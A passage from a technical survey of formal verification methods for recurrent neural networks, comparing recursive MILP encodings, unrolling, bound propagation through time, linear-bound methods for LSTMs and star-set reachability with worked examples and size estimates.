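The 2023 definition combines every x in C_t with every h in I_(t-1). It is exact only if each of these combinations can occur. In an open loop with independent inputs, they all can, because any h in I_(t-1) results from some permitted inputs x_1 to x_(t-1), and any x in C_t may follow them. Applying this argument at each step shows that I_t contains exactly the states the network can reach. An exact I_(t-1) is therefore enough to compute I_t exactly, without a record of the earlier inputs.

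The argument fails when the inputs depend on one another. If a sensor reading can change by at most 1 per step, a hidden state that requires a last reading of 3 cannot be followed by a reading of −3. Keeping the earlier readings as variables and adding a constraint for each consecutive pair fixes this. The earlier inputs are also needed to check a claim that links the output to particular inputs, such as "h_5 reaches 7 only if at least one input was positive", because the set I_5 alone does not record which inputs led to which state.

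Several recurrent layers create another dependence, even if the inputs are independent. Layer 2 at step t receives the output of layer 1 at step t and its own output from step t − 1, and both depend on the earlier inputs. Consider a network with one unit per layer:

- Layer 1 computes u_t = max(0, u_(t-1) + x_t).
- Layer 2 computes v_t = max(0, u_t − v_(t-1)).

Let u and v both start at zero, let x_1 lie in [0, 3], and let x_2 be 0. Then u_1, v_1 and u_2 all equal x_1, so v_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_1) = 0. With a separate set for each layer, u_2 and v_1 each lie in [0, 3], and treating them as independent allows any v_2 from 0 to 3. The hidden state in the definition of I_t must therefore be a single vector containing the states of all recurrent layers.

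### One joint set for the closed loop

In a closed loop, the next input is never independent of the hidden state, because the network's own action helped to produce it. In the loop with s_t = 3 − h_t, every pair reachable after one step has the form (3 − h_1, h_1), with h_1 between 0 and 3. These pairs form a line segment. If a verifier stores the values of s_1 and h_1 as two separate sets, it replaces the segment with a square, and the error spreads from there:

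| Steps taken | s, joint set | h, joint set | s, separate sets | h, separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−3, 3] | 0 | [−3, 3] | 0 |
| 1 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | [−3, 3] | [0, 6] |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | [−6, 3] | [0, 9] |

After one step, the joint and separate sets give the same ranges for s_1 and h_1, but the separate sets lose the relation s_1 = 3 − h_1. At the second step, the network adds s_1 and h_1. The joint set gives h_1 + (3 − h_1) = 3 in every run, while the separate sets allow any sum from 0 to 6. From then on, the separate sets give the hidden state the range [0, 3t], the same as in the open loop, so modeling the environment does not tighten this range.

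With a joint set, the maximum of s_2 is 0, which proves the earlier claim that the state is at most 1 after two steps. With separate sets, the maximum is 3, from the pair s_1 = 0 and h_1 = 0. That pair is impossible because h_1 = 0 makes s_1 equal to 3, so the reported counterexample is not a run of the system.

RMILP avoids this because it keeps s_1 and h_1 as variables in one program, with s_1 = 3 − h_1 among the constraints. This also works when the environment is non-deterministic. Suppose wind adds an unknown w_t between −0.5 and 0.5, so that s_t = 3 − h_t + w_t. Then h_2 = 3 + w_1 and s_2 = w_2 − w_1. The solver finds that s_2 is at most exactly 1, when w_1 = −0.5 and w_2 = 0.5, so the claim is still true.

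Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem against verification methods that use the recursive set definition with independent inputs. They argue that these sets include hidden states that could never arise from the agent's interaction with its environment, and so produce false alarms. Their method collects hidden states by running the agent, trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones, and estimates how much of the feasible region leads to an undesired action. The result is a probability with a statistical error bound. Their objection holds for separate sets but not for RMILP, which excludes the impossible pairs exactly. However, RMILP can do this only if the environment is described by linear constraints, and no such description exists for many trained agents' environments.

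### How to read the 2023 algorithm

The algorithm Hosseini and Lomuscio give for "after k steps C holds" keeps one set for the environment's states and one for each layer of the network. At each time step, it computes each layer's set from the set for the layer below and, if the layer is recurrent, also from that layer's set at the previous step. It then computes the new environment states from the old ones and the set of possible actions.

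Taken literally, as operations on separate sets, the algorithm can be inexact even at the first transition. Suppose the environment subtracts the action from its state, so that s_1 = s_0 − h_1, and s_0 lies in [−3, 3]. Since h_1 is max(0, s_0), the true next states range from −3 to 0. The algorithm would instead subtract every action in [0, 3] from every state in [−3, 3], which gives the range from −6 to 3. Because the computed sets can be too large but never too small, this version would be sound but not complete, although Hosseini and Lomuscio describe the procedure as both.

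The description is correct if the names of the sets stand for constraints that share variables. The abstract hints at this by saying that real and binary variables can encode the sets in linear form, but it does not say which variables the sets share. The clearest evidence is in the experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, who report that their implementation of the 2023 method "is the same as pure RMILP". Two of the three wrote both papers, so the abstract probably meant this. An implementation based only on the abstract should keep a single program with one variable for each state at each step.

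The printed algorithm also starts from C, the set of states that satisfy the property, when it should start from the set of initial states. This mistake can reverse the answer. In the loop with s_t = 3 − h_t, consider the claim "after one step, the state is between 1 and 2". If a state is between 1 and 2, so is the next one, so the printed version returns "true". But the initial states are those in [−3, 3], and s_0 = 3 leads to s_1 = 0, so the claim is false. The mistake recurs inside the algorithm's loop, where the agent observes the states in C at every step instead of the states that the system has reached. Starting from C is correct in the abstract's other algorithm, which checks the claim "C always holds" by testing whether a step can lead out of C.

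## How many variables each encoding needs

Hosseini and Lomuscio say that their recursive method uses fewer variables than the unrolling construction in RNSVerify "and, hence, is more efficient", but they give no counts for either method. The sizes of RNSVerify's programs are known from its paper. The only figure for the recursive encoding is an upper bound published two years later, so part of the comparison relies on an estimate.

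### RNSVerify's published sizes

Akintunde and colleagues list the size of each program that RNSVerify built to check the 16-hidden-unit pendulum agent after T steps. Input on Start multiplies each input by its weights before carrying it forward, while Input on Demand carries the input forward unchanged.

| T | Input on Start: variables | Input on Start: constraints | Input on Demand: variables | Input on Demand: constraints |
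|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 336 | 273 | 336 |
| 2 | 736 | 736 (printed) | 620 | 766 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,806 | 1,055 | 1,306 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 3,101 | 1,590 | 1,971 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 4,876 | 2,237 | 2,776 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 7,211 | 3,008 | 3,736 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 10,186 | 3,915 | 4,866 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 13,881 | 4,970 | 6,181 |

Eight steps take 41 times as many variables as one step under Input on Start, and 18 times as many under Input on Demand. The paper gives no formula for this growth, but two cubic polynomials, fitted to the table, reproduce all 16 variable counts exactly:

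- Input on Start: 2 + 143T + 32T(T+1) + (32/3)T(T+1)(T+2)
- Input on Demand: 2 + 207T + 32T(T+1) + 2(T−1)T(T+1)

A cubic has only four coefficients to adjust, so an exact match at eight points is unlikely to be a coincidence. The constraints follow the same pattern:

- Input on Start: 1 + 175T + 40T(T+1) + (40/3)T(T+1)(T+2)
- Input on Demand: 1 + 255T + 40T(T+1) + (5/2)(T−1)T(T+1)

These two formulas match every printed constraint count except the 736 for Input on Start at two steps, where the formula gives 911. The printed number equals the variable count beside it, so it is probably a copying error.

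### Where the cube comes from

The number of variables grows cubically because each unrolled network carries inputs through its layers until they are used, and the closed loop adds a new unrolled network at every step.

Under Input on Start, nodes can be counted in blocks of 16, because a hidden state and a multiplied input each fill 16 nodes. The unrolled network for length L has L blocks in its first layer, L − 1 in its second, and so on down to one, for a total of L(L+1)/2. The size of a single network therefore grows with the square of its length. A claim about step T needs the networks for every length from 1 to T, because the agent acts once at every step. Together, these networks contain T(T+1)(T+2)/6 blocks. For T = 3, that is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 blocks.

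The cubic term in the fit for variables is exactly 64 times the number of blocks, or four variables per node. For constraints, it is 80 times the number of blocks, or five constraints per node.

An earlier program by the same group has nearly the same ratios. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) verified a pendulum controller without memory. Their program for one step had 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and 1,214 constraints, or about four variables and five constraints for each binary variable. The encoding printed in the paper needs only two variables per ReLU, its output and its binary variable, because the weighted sum can be written directly into the inequalities. Total counts therefore depend partly on how the programmer writes the constraints, and two tools' totals are comparable only if their programmers write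 the constraints the same way.

Input on Demand needs variables for the hidden states and for copies of waiting observations. The network for length L computes L hidden states, so all T networks compute T(T+1)/2. At 64 variables each, these contribute 32T(T+1) variables. The network for length L also holds L(L−1)/2 copies of waiting observations, for a total of (T−1)T(T+1)/6 over all T networks. Each copy must use 12 variables to match the cubic term in the fit, and the constraint formula gives 15 constraints per copy.

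At four variables and five constraints per node, those figures correspond to three numbers per observation, but the paper describes two inputs, the angle and the angular velocity. Nor can 15 constraints be divided equally between two inputs. The program may have given the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself, but the paper does not say so. With three inputs, the first layer for eight steps would have 37 nodes under Input on Demand, not the 30 calculated earlier from two inputs.

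The lower-order terms are harder to match to parts of the encoding. The constant 2 probably stands for the pendulum's starting angle and velocity. The environment's transition and the network's output layer, which occur once per step, should account for most of the linear term. Under Input on Start, the quadratic term corresponds to L extra blocks in the network for length L. A separate layer that holds all L products before the network computes h_1 would explain these blocks.

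At the lengths in the table, the cubic term accounts for a much larger share of the variables in Input on Start than in Input on Demand. At eight steps, it contributes 7,680 of the 11,130 variables in Input on Start and 1,008 of the 4,970 in Input on Demand. If the fit continues to hold, variables for waiting inputs outnumber all the others in the Input on Demand program only from 22 steps onward.

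### The recursive bound and an estimate

Hosseini and colleagues bound the number of variables in the recursive encoding as part of their proof that bounded verification is decidable. They divide the variables of one step into three kinds: free variables, dependent variables that the constraints define in terms of the free ones, and discrete variables, which are usually binary. After t steps, the program has at most t + 1 times as many variables of each kind as a single step, so the number of variables grows at most linearly with t.

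The program for the one-unit network, for example, starts with one variable and gains four at each step. After T steps it has 4T + 1 variables (13 for three steps and 17 for four), which is within the bound of 4(T + 1).

Hosseini and colleagues report run times for RMILP but no program sizes, and they did not run it on the 2019 pendulum agent. Its size there can be estimated from RNSVerify's own count for one step. Of the 273 variables, two appear to describe the start, which leaves 271 for the step itself. A later step also has to add W_h h_(t-1) to each weighted sum, but h_(t-1) is already in the program, so this takes more coefficients and no new variables. If each step costs as much as the first, the recursive program has about 2 + 271T variables:

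| T | Input on Start | Input on Demand | Recursive (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 273 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 1,086 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 2,170 |
| 20 | 114,862 (from the fit) | 33,542 (from the fit) | 5,422 |

At eight steps, the estimate is less than half the size of the Input on Demand program and about a fifth the size of the Input on Start program. At 20 steps, it is about 1/6 and 1/21 of their sizes, respectively. Writing the constraints differently would change the 271, but the growth would still be linear.

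### Fewer variables than which unrolling?

The claim of fewer variables is clearly right compared with RNSVerify for any closed-loop run of more than one step, but it does not hold compared with unrolling in general.

Jacoby and colleagues describe an unrolling in which the nodes of each copy serve as the memory of the next. For n memory units and T steps, they count (T − 1)n new nodes. With 16 hidden units, that is 112 new nodes at eight steps and 304 at 20. This count grows linearly with T and covers only the nodes that replace memory units. Each copy also has its own inputs and outputs, so the whole network also grows linearly, to T times its original size, as they note for their five-step example.

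Jacoby and colleagues' objection to the size of unrolled networks applies equally to the recursive encoding, which has the same variables as their chain.

The 2018 program for the memoryless controller is further evidence that unrolling a closed loop need not cause cubic growth. It contains one copy of the controller and one of the environment per step, and Akintunde and colleagues report approximately 973T variables and 1,214T constraints for T steps. Cubic growth began only when the group moved to agents with memory. At one step, the memoryless controller's program is more than three times as large as the recurrent agent's because the two systems use different networks, but under Input on Start the recurrent agent's program is larger from seven steps on.

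### Open loops, closed loops and binary variables

The comparison also depends on whether the network runs in an open or a closed loop. For an open-loop claim about the output at step T, one unrolled network is enough, so one of the two causes of cubic growth disappears. The number of nodes in the unrolled networks, with n hidden units and m inputs per step, is then as follows:

| Construction | Open loop, output at step T | Closed loop, state after T steps |
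|---|---|---|
| Input on Start | nT(T+1)/2 | nT(T+1)(T+2)/6 |
| Input on Demand | nT + mT(T−1)/2 | nT(T+1)/2 + m(T−1)T(T+1)/6 |
| Shared states or RMILP | nT | nT |

These formulas follow from the layer widths and exclude the input and output layers and the environment. In an open loop, the node counts of both RNSVerify constructions grow with the square of the number of steps. Input on Demand stays close to the shared chain's linear count when each input has few numbers. With 16 hidden units, two numbers per input and eight steps, it has 184 nodes, compared with 128 for the shared chain and 576 for Input on Start.

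Most of this difference need not involve binary variables. A waiting value only has to reach a later layer unchanged, so an equation can copy it there, or the program can reuse the original variable. Even if a verifier requires a ReLU at every node, most waiting values still need no binary variable, because a ReLU whose input is never negative is stable.

As described earlier, the verifier can carry a value v through several layers as the pair ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Both outputs of the first layer are non-negative, so every later ReLU that copies them is stable. The pair may therefore need binary variables in the first layer, but not in later layers.

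If waiting values are encoded without binary variables, all the constructions in the table have the same nT hidden-state ReLUs in an open loop, so they need at most nT binary variables for the recurrent layer. In that case, recursion reduces the number of continuous variables and their constraints, but not the number of binary variables.

In a closed loop, RNSVerify also repeats the ReLUs that compute hidden states. With n hidden units and T steps, its unrolled networks contain nT(T+1)/2 of these ReLUs, while the recursive program contains nT. For 16 hidden units and eight steps, that is 576 compared with 128. Hosseini and colleagues tested a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 units for up to ten steps. It has 64 such ReLUs per step, so ten steps require 640 if the states are shared and 3,520 if each action gets a new unrolling. Environment approximations add more binary variables,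 but both encodings need those only once per step.

Akintunde and colleagues do not separate binary from continuous variables in their table. Waiting values and hidden states each appear to add four variables and five constraints per node, which suggests that RNSVerify gave both the full ReLU encoding. In that case, the Input on Start program for eight steps contained about 1,344 avoidable binary variables for waiting values, in addition to the 576 for hidden states. Gurobi may have eliminated many of them before its search began, so it may have searched a smaller program than the one RNSVerify built.

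### Program size and search

Repeating hidden states adds binary variables but, apart from ties at zero, no new on/off combinations, because two copies of the same ReLU are both on or both off in any real run. The 576 hidden-state ReLUs in the eight-step example therefore have at most 2^128 consistent combinations, the same bound as for the 128 ReLUs in the recursive program. The disadvantage of the longer program is its looser relaxation, as in the earlier example with h_1 and g_1.

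Even with the linear program, the search can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. With 16 hidden units, one more time step can multiply the number of on/off combinations by 2^16, or 65,536, while adding only about 271 variables.

The "hence" in Hosseini and Lomuscio's claim does not follow from the number of variables alone, since the number of unstable ReLUs matters more. Hosseini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the direct encoding of 2023 reduces the growth in size but still often leads to problems that are infeasible to solve. They therefore compute bounds before the search starts, to fix as many of the binary variables as possible.

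## Carrying bounds through time to shrink the search

Before the search, Hosseini and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds for every value, carrying them from one time step to the next. Sometimes these bounds prove the claim by themselves. If not, they still show which ReLUs need no binary variable.

### Bound propagation through time

Hosseini and colleagues call this computation bound propagation through time (BPT). It works on the environment's state and the hidden state together:

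1. Take the smallest box that contains all permitted starting states, which means a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. Push the box through one time step, computing limits that hold for every point in it.
3. Start the next step from the resulting box, and repeat up to step k.
4. Return "true" if the last box satisfies the claim, and "unknown" otherwise.

Each box contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones, so BPT is sound but incomplete and can never return "false".

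The test printed for step 4 needs a correction. For a claim c·s ≤ d, it checks only two corners of the box, one with all variables at their lower limits and one with all at their upper limits. That is enough only if the entries of c all have the same sign. For example, if s_1 and s_2 both range over [0, 1], the claim s_1 − s_2 ≤ 0.5 holds at both corners, where the difference is 0, but fails at s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 0, where it is 1. The test should use a variable's upper limit where its entry in c is positive and its lower limit where the entry is negative.

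Step 2 can use any bound propagation method. Interval propagation, the simplest, adds up the worst case of each term in a sum. Linear bound propagation bounds each value between two linear functions of earlier values, which takes more computation but usually gives tighter bounds.

### The two-input example

The 2025 paper illustrates BPT with a network that has two inputs, an ordinary layer of two units and one recurrent unit:

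- y_1 = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)
- y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
- z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t-1)), with z_0 = 0

Here, the subscripts of x and y indicate components, not time steps. Both inputs take new values in [0, 1] at every step. The claim is that z_t is at most 2, first for t = 2 and then for t = 3.

With intervals, −x_1 + x_2 lies in [−1, 1], so y_1 lies in [0, 1]. x_1 + x_2 lies in [0, 2], and so does y_2. Therefore y_1 − y_2 lies in [−2, 1], so z_1 lies in [0, 1]. Each further step raises the upper limit by 1, so z_2 lies in [0, 2] and z_3 in [0, 3]. BPT proves the claim for t = 2 and returns "unknown" for t = 3.

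In fact z is always 0. Since x_1 + x_2 is never negative, y_2 = x_1 + x_2. If x_2 ≥ x_1, then y_1 = x_2 − x_1 and y_1 − y_2 = −2x_1. If x_2 < x_1, then y_1 = 0 and y_1 − y_2 = −(x_1 + x_2). Neither difference can be positive, so z stays at 0.

The intervals are too wide because they treat y_1 and y_2 as independent. The difference y_1 - y_2 can reach its upper limit of 1 only if y_1 is 1, which requires x_2 = 1, and y_2 is 0, which requires x_2 = 0. No input satisfies both, and the recurrent unit adds the error again at every step.

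(The paper's text goes on to test z_3 against 3, where the property has 2. The slip matters to a reader following the argument, because the interval bounds already prove z_3 ≤ 3.)

### Removing binary variables before the search

The network has three ReLUs per step, so a direct encoding for T = 3 has nine binary variables, with up to 512 combinations. The interval bounds show that the input of y_2 is never negative, so its ReLU always returns its input unchanged. Replacing it with the sum x_1 + x_2 removes one binary variable per step. The ReLUs of y_1 and z stay unstable, which leaves six binary variables and at most 64 combinations. RMILP, the exact recursive encoding, then proves the claim for t = 3.

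Before the solver starts, the procedure that Hosseini and colleagues call adaptive splitting removes the binary variable of every ReLU that BPT shows to be stable. Despite the name, the procedure they describe doesn't split anything. Similar rules work for other piecewise-linear activations.

In their experiments, BPT rarely settled a claim on its own. It proved 7 of 30 claims about the tilt of a simulated lunar lander, all within the first three steps and each in at most 0.2 seconds. It proved none of the claims that a pendulum eventually swings upright. (One lander entry looks misplaced. At step 3, the table lists BPT as proving that the tilt stays below π/30 but not that it stays below π/20 or π/10, which both follow from the first claim.) At later steps, the bounds still made the exact search faster.

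### Why loose bounds cost more at later steps

The big-M constraints use l and u as coefficients, so a loose bound also weakens the relaxed program, whose triangles cap a ReLU's output at u(a − l)/(u − l). At a = 0 this cap is −lu/(u − l), while the true output is 0. For the recurrent unit in the example, l is −2 and the interval method gives u = t, so the output at a = 0 can be too high by 0.67 at step 1, 1 at step 2 and 1.2 at step 3. Any excess at one step enters the sum at the next. To limit the complexity of their reachable sets, Zhang and Xu score each unstable ReLU by the area of the triangle that replaces it, −lu/2.

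The upper limits on z_t in the example come out as follows:

| Step | Interval bounds | Relaxed program with interval bounds | Linear bounds | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The relaxed program reaches its maximum with all inputs at zero. The triangle for y_1 then allows y_1 to be 0.5 while y_2 is 0, so z_1 can be 1 × (0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.83. At step 2 the sum is 1.33 and z_2 can be 2 × (1.33 + 2)/4 = 1.67. The same calculation gives 2.5 at step 3, which is above 2, so the solver has to branch.

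Linear bounds do better because they keep x_1 and x_2 in the expression. The upper side of the triangle gives y_1 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2. Subtracting y_2 = x_1 + x_2 gives

y_1 − y_2 ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)x_1 − (1/2)x_2

which is at most 1/2. Each step now adds at most 0.5, so z_3 ≤ 1.5, and the claim follows with no search at all. If BPT used linear bounds here, it would return "true" for t = 3 and fail only from step 5 onward, where the limit is 2.5.

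In larger networks, interval bounds can grow much faster than this. The width of the interval entering a hidden unit is at least the sum of the previous states' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If these absolute weights add up to 2 for every unit and the ReLUs don't clip the intervals, the widths at least double at each step and are more than a thousand times as large after ten steps.

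### Tightening the bounds by optimisation

Optimisation-based bound tightening gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. For each unstable unit, it solves one problem to find the largest possible value of the unit's input and another to find the smallest, subject to the constraints of the earlier layers. In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) keep the binary variables in these smaller problems and stop work on a unit as soon as the sign of its input is certain.

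They tested the method on feed-forward digit classifiers with 256 ReLUs per layer, and compared it with CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, and with α-CROWN, which also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient steps. Times are averages in seconds, with a limit of 20 minutes per instance:

| Source of the bounds | Unstable ReLUs | Tightening time | Solving time | Instances settled, of 85 |
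|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| Optimisation over all earlier layers | 102 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| Optimisation over a window of layers | 102 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

Computing the bounds by optimisation took far longer than with CROWN but saved more time than that in the final solve. It also used up to 512 processor threads at once, and with a short time budget, the bounds that were quicker to compute settled more instances. The window version includes only the last few layers in each small problem and restricts the values entering the window to a box. On one instance, a window of two layers stabilised no ReLUs in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three did almost as well as using all the layers.

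Zhao and colleagues did not test RNNs, but the recursive program has one block of constraints per time step, so a window could cover the last few steps. In the two-input example, a window of one step is enough. The largest value of y_1 − y_2 + z_0 is 0, so z_1 is always 0 and its ReLU is stable. The same holds for steps 2 and 3. Each one-step problem has one binary variable, for y_1, while the full program had six.

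The example is unusually easy. An RNN with 64 hidden units could need 128 such problems per step, or 1,280 for ten steps. Problems for the same step can run in parallel, but each step depends on the bounds from the previous one.

### One piece or one step at a time

BPT replaces the reachable states with a box after every step, as in the "concrete" analysis described earlier. The "symbolic" alternative analyzes all the steps together. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compare the two in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* and prove when the joint analysis gives tighter bounds. Their terms can confuse readers who know RMILP, because they use "recursive" for the analysis that computes a box, or another simple shape, after each step and discards the constraints that produced it. "Repeated" is a safer word for that analysis, and "one-piece" works for the joint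 analysis, which they call "one-shot".

The one-piece analysis is not always tighter, even though it works from the full description of the system. Chen and colleagues found a counterexample in a ReLU network that approximates an oscillator with two state variables. The repeated analysis gave tighter boxes when they carried linear bounds forward from the inputs, but the one-piece analysis gave tighter boxes when they worked backward from the output.

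Chen and colleagues prove that the one-piece bounds are never looser than the repeated ones if the verifier is what they call separable. A separable verifier optimises over a separate group of constraints for each operation in the network, and no two groups share auxiliary variables. The exact mixed-integer encoding is separable because each ReLU has its own binary variable. Backward linear bounds and the linear program built from triangles are also separable. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable formulation for forward linear bounds.

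The proof compares the states that each analysis allows after step 1. In the repeated analysis, the state must lie inside a shape with N flat faces. For each face, some solution of the first step's constraints must reach at least as far out as the state does, but the solution can differ between faces. In the one-piece analysis, the state must belong to a single solution. Any such state is also allowed in the repeated analysis, because the same solution works for all N faces. The repeated analysis therefore maximises over all of these states and possibly more, so its maximum cannot be smaller. Adding faces narrows the gap, as Chen and colleagues saw when they went from four to eight on the oscillator, but each face requires solving another optimisation problem.

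Their main experiment used a feed-forward network, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, that approximates a cart and pole together with their controller. With the triangle relaxation, the boxes from the repeated analysis were too wide to be informative by step 8, while the bounds from the one-piece analysis remained informative for 30 steps. For eight steps, the one-piece analysis took 161.3 seconds of solver time, compared with 3.1 seconds for the repeated analysis. In a second experiment, with disturbances and backward linear bounds, the one-piece analysis was again tighter, but both became too loose after three steps. Analysing the steps together removes the error from the boxes but not the error from relaxing each unit.

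None of these networks has a hidden state. The theorem applies to unrolled networks of any architecture, though, so it covers RNNs too.

It also fits the case for recursion. RMILP keeps the constraints of every step, so in these terms it is a one-piece analysis with an exact verifier and loses no precision. A loose box only lengthens its search. BPT is a repeated analysis that does lose precision, so a loose box can prevent it from finding a proof.

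Chen and colleagues suggest analysing as many steps together as time and memory allow. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) takes this approach for controllers that work from images. It divides the states into small cells and unrolls m steps at a time from each. It must also run the analysis for every number of steps from 1 to m − 1 to cover the times in between. *Closing the Loop*, which keeps all the steps in one graph, branches on the environment's state at any step as well as on unstable ReLUs. It chooses each split using the gradient of the final bound, which estimates how much the split would improve that bound.

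### Linear bounds for RNNs and LSTMs

Linear bounds also apply to LSTMs and GRUs, which have smooth gates that a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent exactly. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) introduced these bounds for RNN classifiers in *POPQORN*. They used them to check robustness, meaning whether the predicted label stays the same when every input in the sequence may change by up to ε.

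POPQORN bounds each activation between two lines over the range of its input. Starting from the output, it replaces each activation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient, and continues back to the first time step. The result is a linear function of all the inputs, whose maximum can be computed with a formula. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the bounds still prove the label. POPQORN analyzes the whole network in one piece, but its relaxation is much coarser than the exact encoding. Computing the input ranges at each time step takes a separate backward pass, so the number of substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length.

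An LSTM is harder to bound because its gates multiply two varying quantities, for example the sigmoid of one value and the tanh of another. The product forms a curved surface, so POPQORN bounds it with planes instead of lines and finds the planes by gradient descent. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to bound 1,000 samples of four time steps, and a day for samples of 14 time steps.

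Later work concentrated on finding better planes. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented a verifier named Prover. It samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane below them. It then uses a formula to compute the furthest that plane rises above the surface anywhere in the region, and lowers the plane by that amount. It finds planes above the surface in the same way.

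The closest plane for each unit is not always the best one for the final proof, so Prover computes five candidates per bound and adjusts their weights by gradient descent on the claim being verified. In a small example with a single LSTM step, the claim is that the correct output exceeds the other one. With one closest plane per bound, the lower limit on their difference was −0.11. Weighted combinations raised it to 0.01, which proves the claim. Ryou and colleagues used Prover on speech classifiers, for which they found POPQORN too slow.

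*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to choose the planes. Its tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the volume between the upper and lower planes and a measure of how far the planes tilt. On an LSTM that reads each digit image in four steps, DeepPrism certified 83% of the images at one noise level, compared with 45% for Prover with single planes. With seven steps, the figures were 53% and 14%. The gain was at most two percentage points on a set of spoken commands, and it was also small on the digits when both tools combined several planes. According to the paper, Cert-RNN, a 2021 verifier, also obtained tighter bounds than POPQORN by using tangents to the sigmoid and tanh curves and treating the products case by case.

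The penalty on tilt is a likelier reason for the improvement than the joint choice of the two planes, which Lin and colleagues partly credit. In their formulas, both the volume and the tilt measure separate into a term for the upper plane and a term for the lower plane, and no constraint links the two, so solving for each plane alone would give equally good results. The tilt penalty is also the new part of the method. Minimising the volume is nearly what Prover does already, since the average height of a plane over many evenly spread points is its height at the centre.

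Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's bounds and split selected units, much as a mixed-integer solver branches. They rank the unstable units by estimated influence on the output, keep the top five, and split them in time order, earliest first, because an early split tightens every later bound. They raised ε in increments of 0.001 until the proof failed without splitting, then counted how often it succeeded with splitting at that same ε. Each success may therefore represent only a very small gain in certified noise.

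For a network of 128 ReLUs reading images as sequences, splitting made 25 of 50 failed proofs succeed at eight steps but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. According to Lin and Hong, this is because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error as the sequence gets longer.

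## Propagating sets without unrolling

Bound propagation stores a box or a few linear limits for each step, and RMILP stores constraints. A third approach stores the reachable set itself, in its exact shape where possible, and computes the set for step t from the set for step t − 1. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to ReLU RNNs using star sets, which earlier tools had used for feed-forward networks.

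### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v_1 to v_k, and linear constraints on k coefficients. It contains every point

x = c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_k v_k

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. Tran and colleagues call the coefficients predicate variables. Suppose an attacker may change each of the m numbers in an input by up to 0.01. The centre is then the original input, each number has its own basis vector, and every coefficient lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

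Three operations on stars are cheap and exact:

- A linear map Wx + b turns the centre into Wc + b and each basis vector v into Wv. The constraints stay the same.
- Cutting the set with a linear inequality adds one constraint on the coefficients. The centre and basis vectors stay the same.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. To compute it, add the centres, list the basis vectors of both stars, and keep the constraints of both.

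Let H_t be the set of hidden states at step t and X_t the set of permitted inputs. With ⊕ for the Minkowski sum, the update is

H_t = ReLU((W_h H_(t-1) + b) ⊕ W_x X_t)

(Where the paper writes this out for a general step, it uses the input set of the previous step by mistake. The printed algorithm uses the right one.)

To apply the ReLU, the method goes through the units one at a time and checks the range of each unit's input. A stable unit either keeps its value or becomes zero throughout the star. An unstable unit splits the star in two. One part has the added constraint that the input is at least zero, and the unit keeps its value. The other has the opposite constraint, and the unit's entries in the centre and basis vectors become zero.

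### Two steps of the one-unit network

In the network h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t), with inputs in [−3, 3], the first input set has centre 0, basis vector 1 and a coefficient α_1 between −3 and 3. The ReLU splits it into a star with h_1 = α_1, where α_1 ≥ 0, and a star with h_1 = 0, where α_1 ≤ 0. At step 2, the Minkowski sum adds α_2 to both, and each splits again:

| Unit at steps 1 and 2 | Constraints, besides −3 ≤ α_1, α_2 ≤ 3 | h_2 | Range of h_2 |
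|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | α_1 ≥ 0, α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0 | α_1 + α_2 | [0, 6] |
| on, off | α_1 ≥ 0, α_1 + α_2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | α_1 ≤ 0, α_2 ≥ 0 | α_2 | [0, 3] |
| off, off | α_1 ≤ 0, α_2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top star alone covers [0, 6], the same range that all four stars cover together. The other three still carry information, because their constraints record which inputs lead to which states. This makes it possible to check claims that relate the output to particular inputs.

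The exact method also finds every counterexample. The claim "h_2 is at most 5" fails in the top star wherever α_1 + α_2 > 5. Those input pairs fill a triangle with corners (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3), apart from the edge where the sum is exactly 5. A mixed-integer solver would normally return a single pair. Tran and colleagues prove that their exact method always yields the full set of violating input sequences, with one piece per violating star.

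### How the number of stars grows

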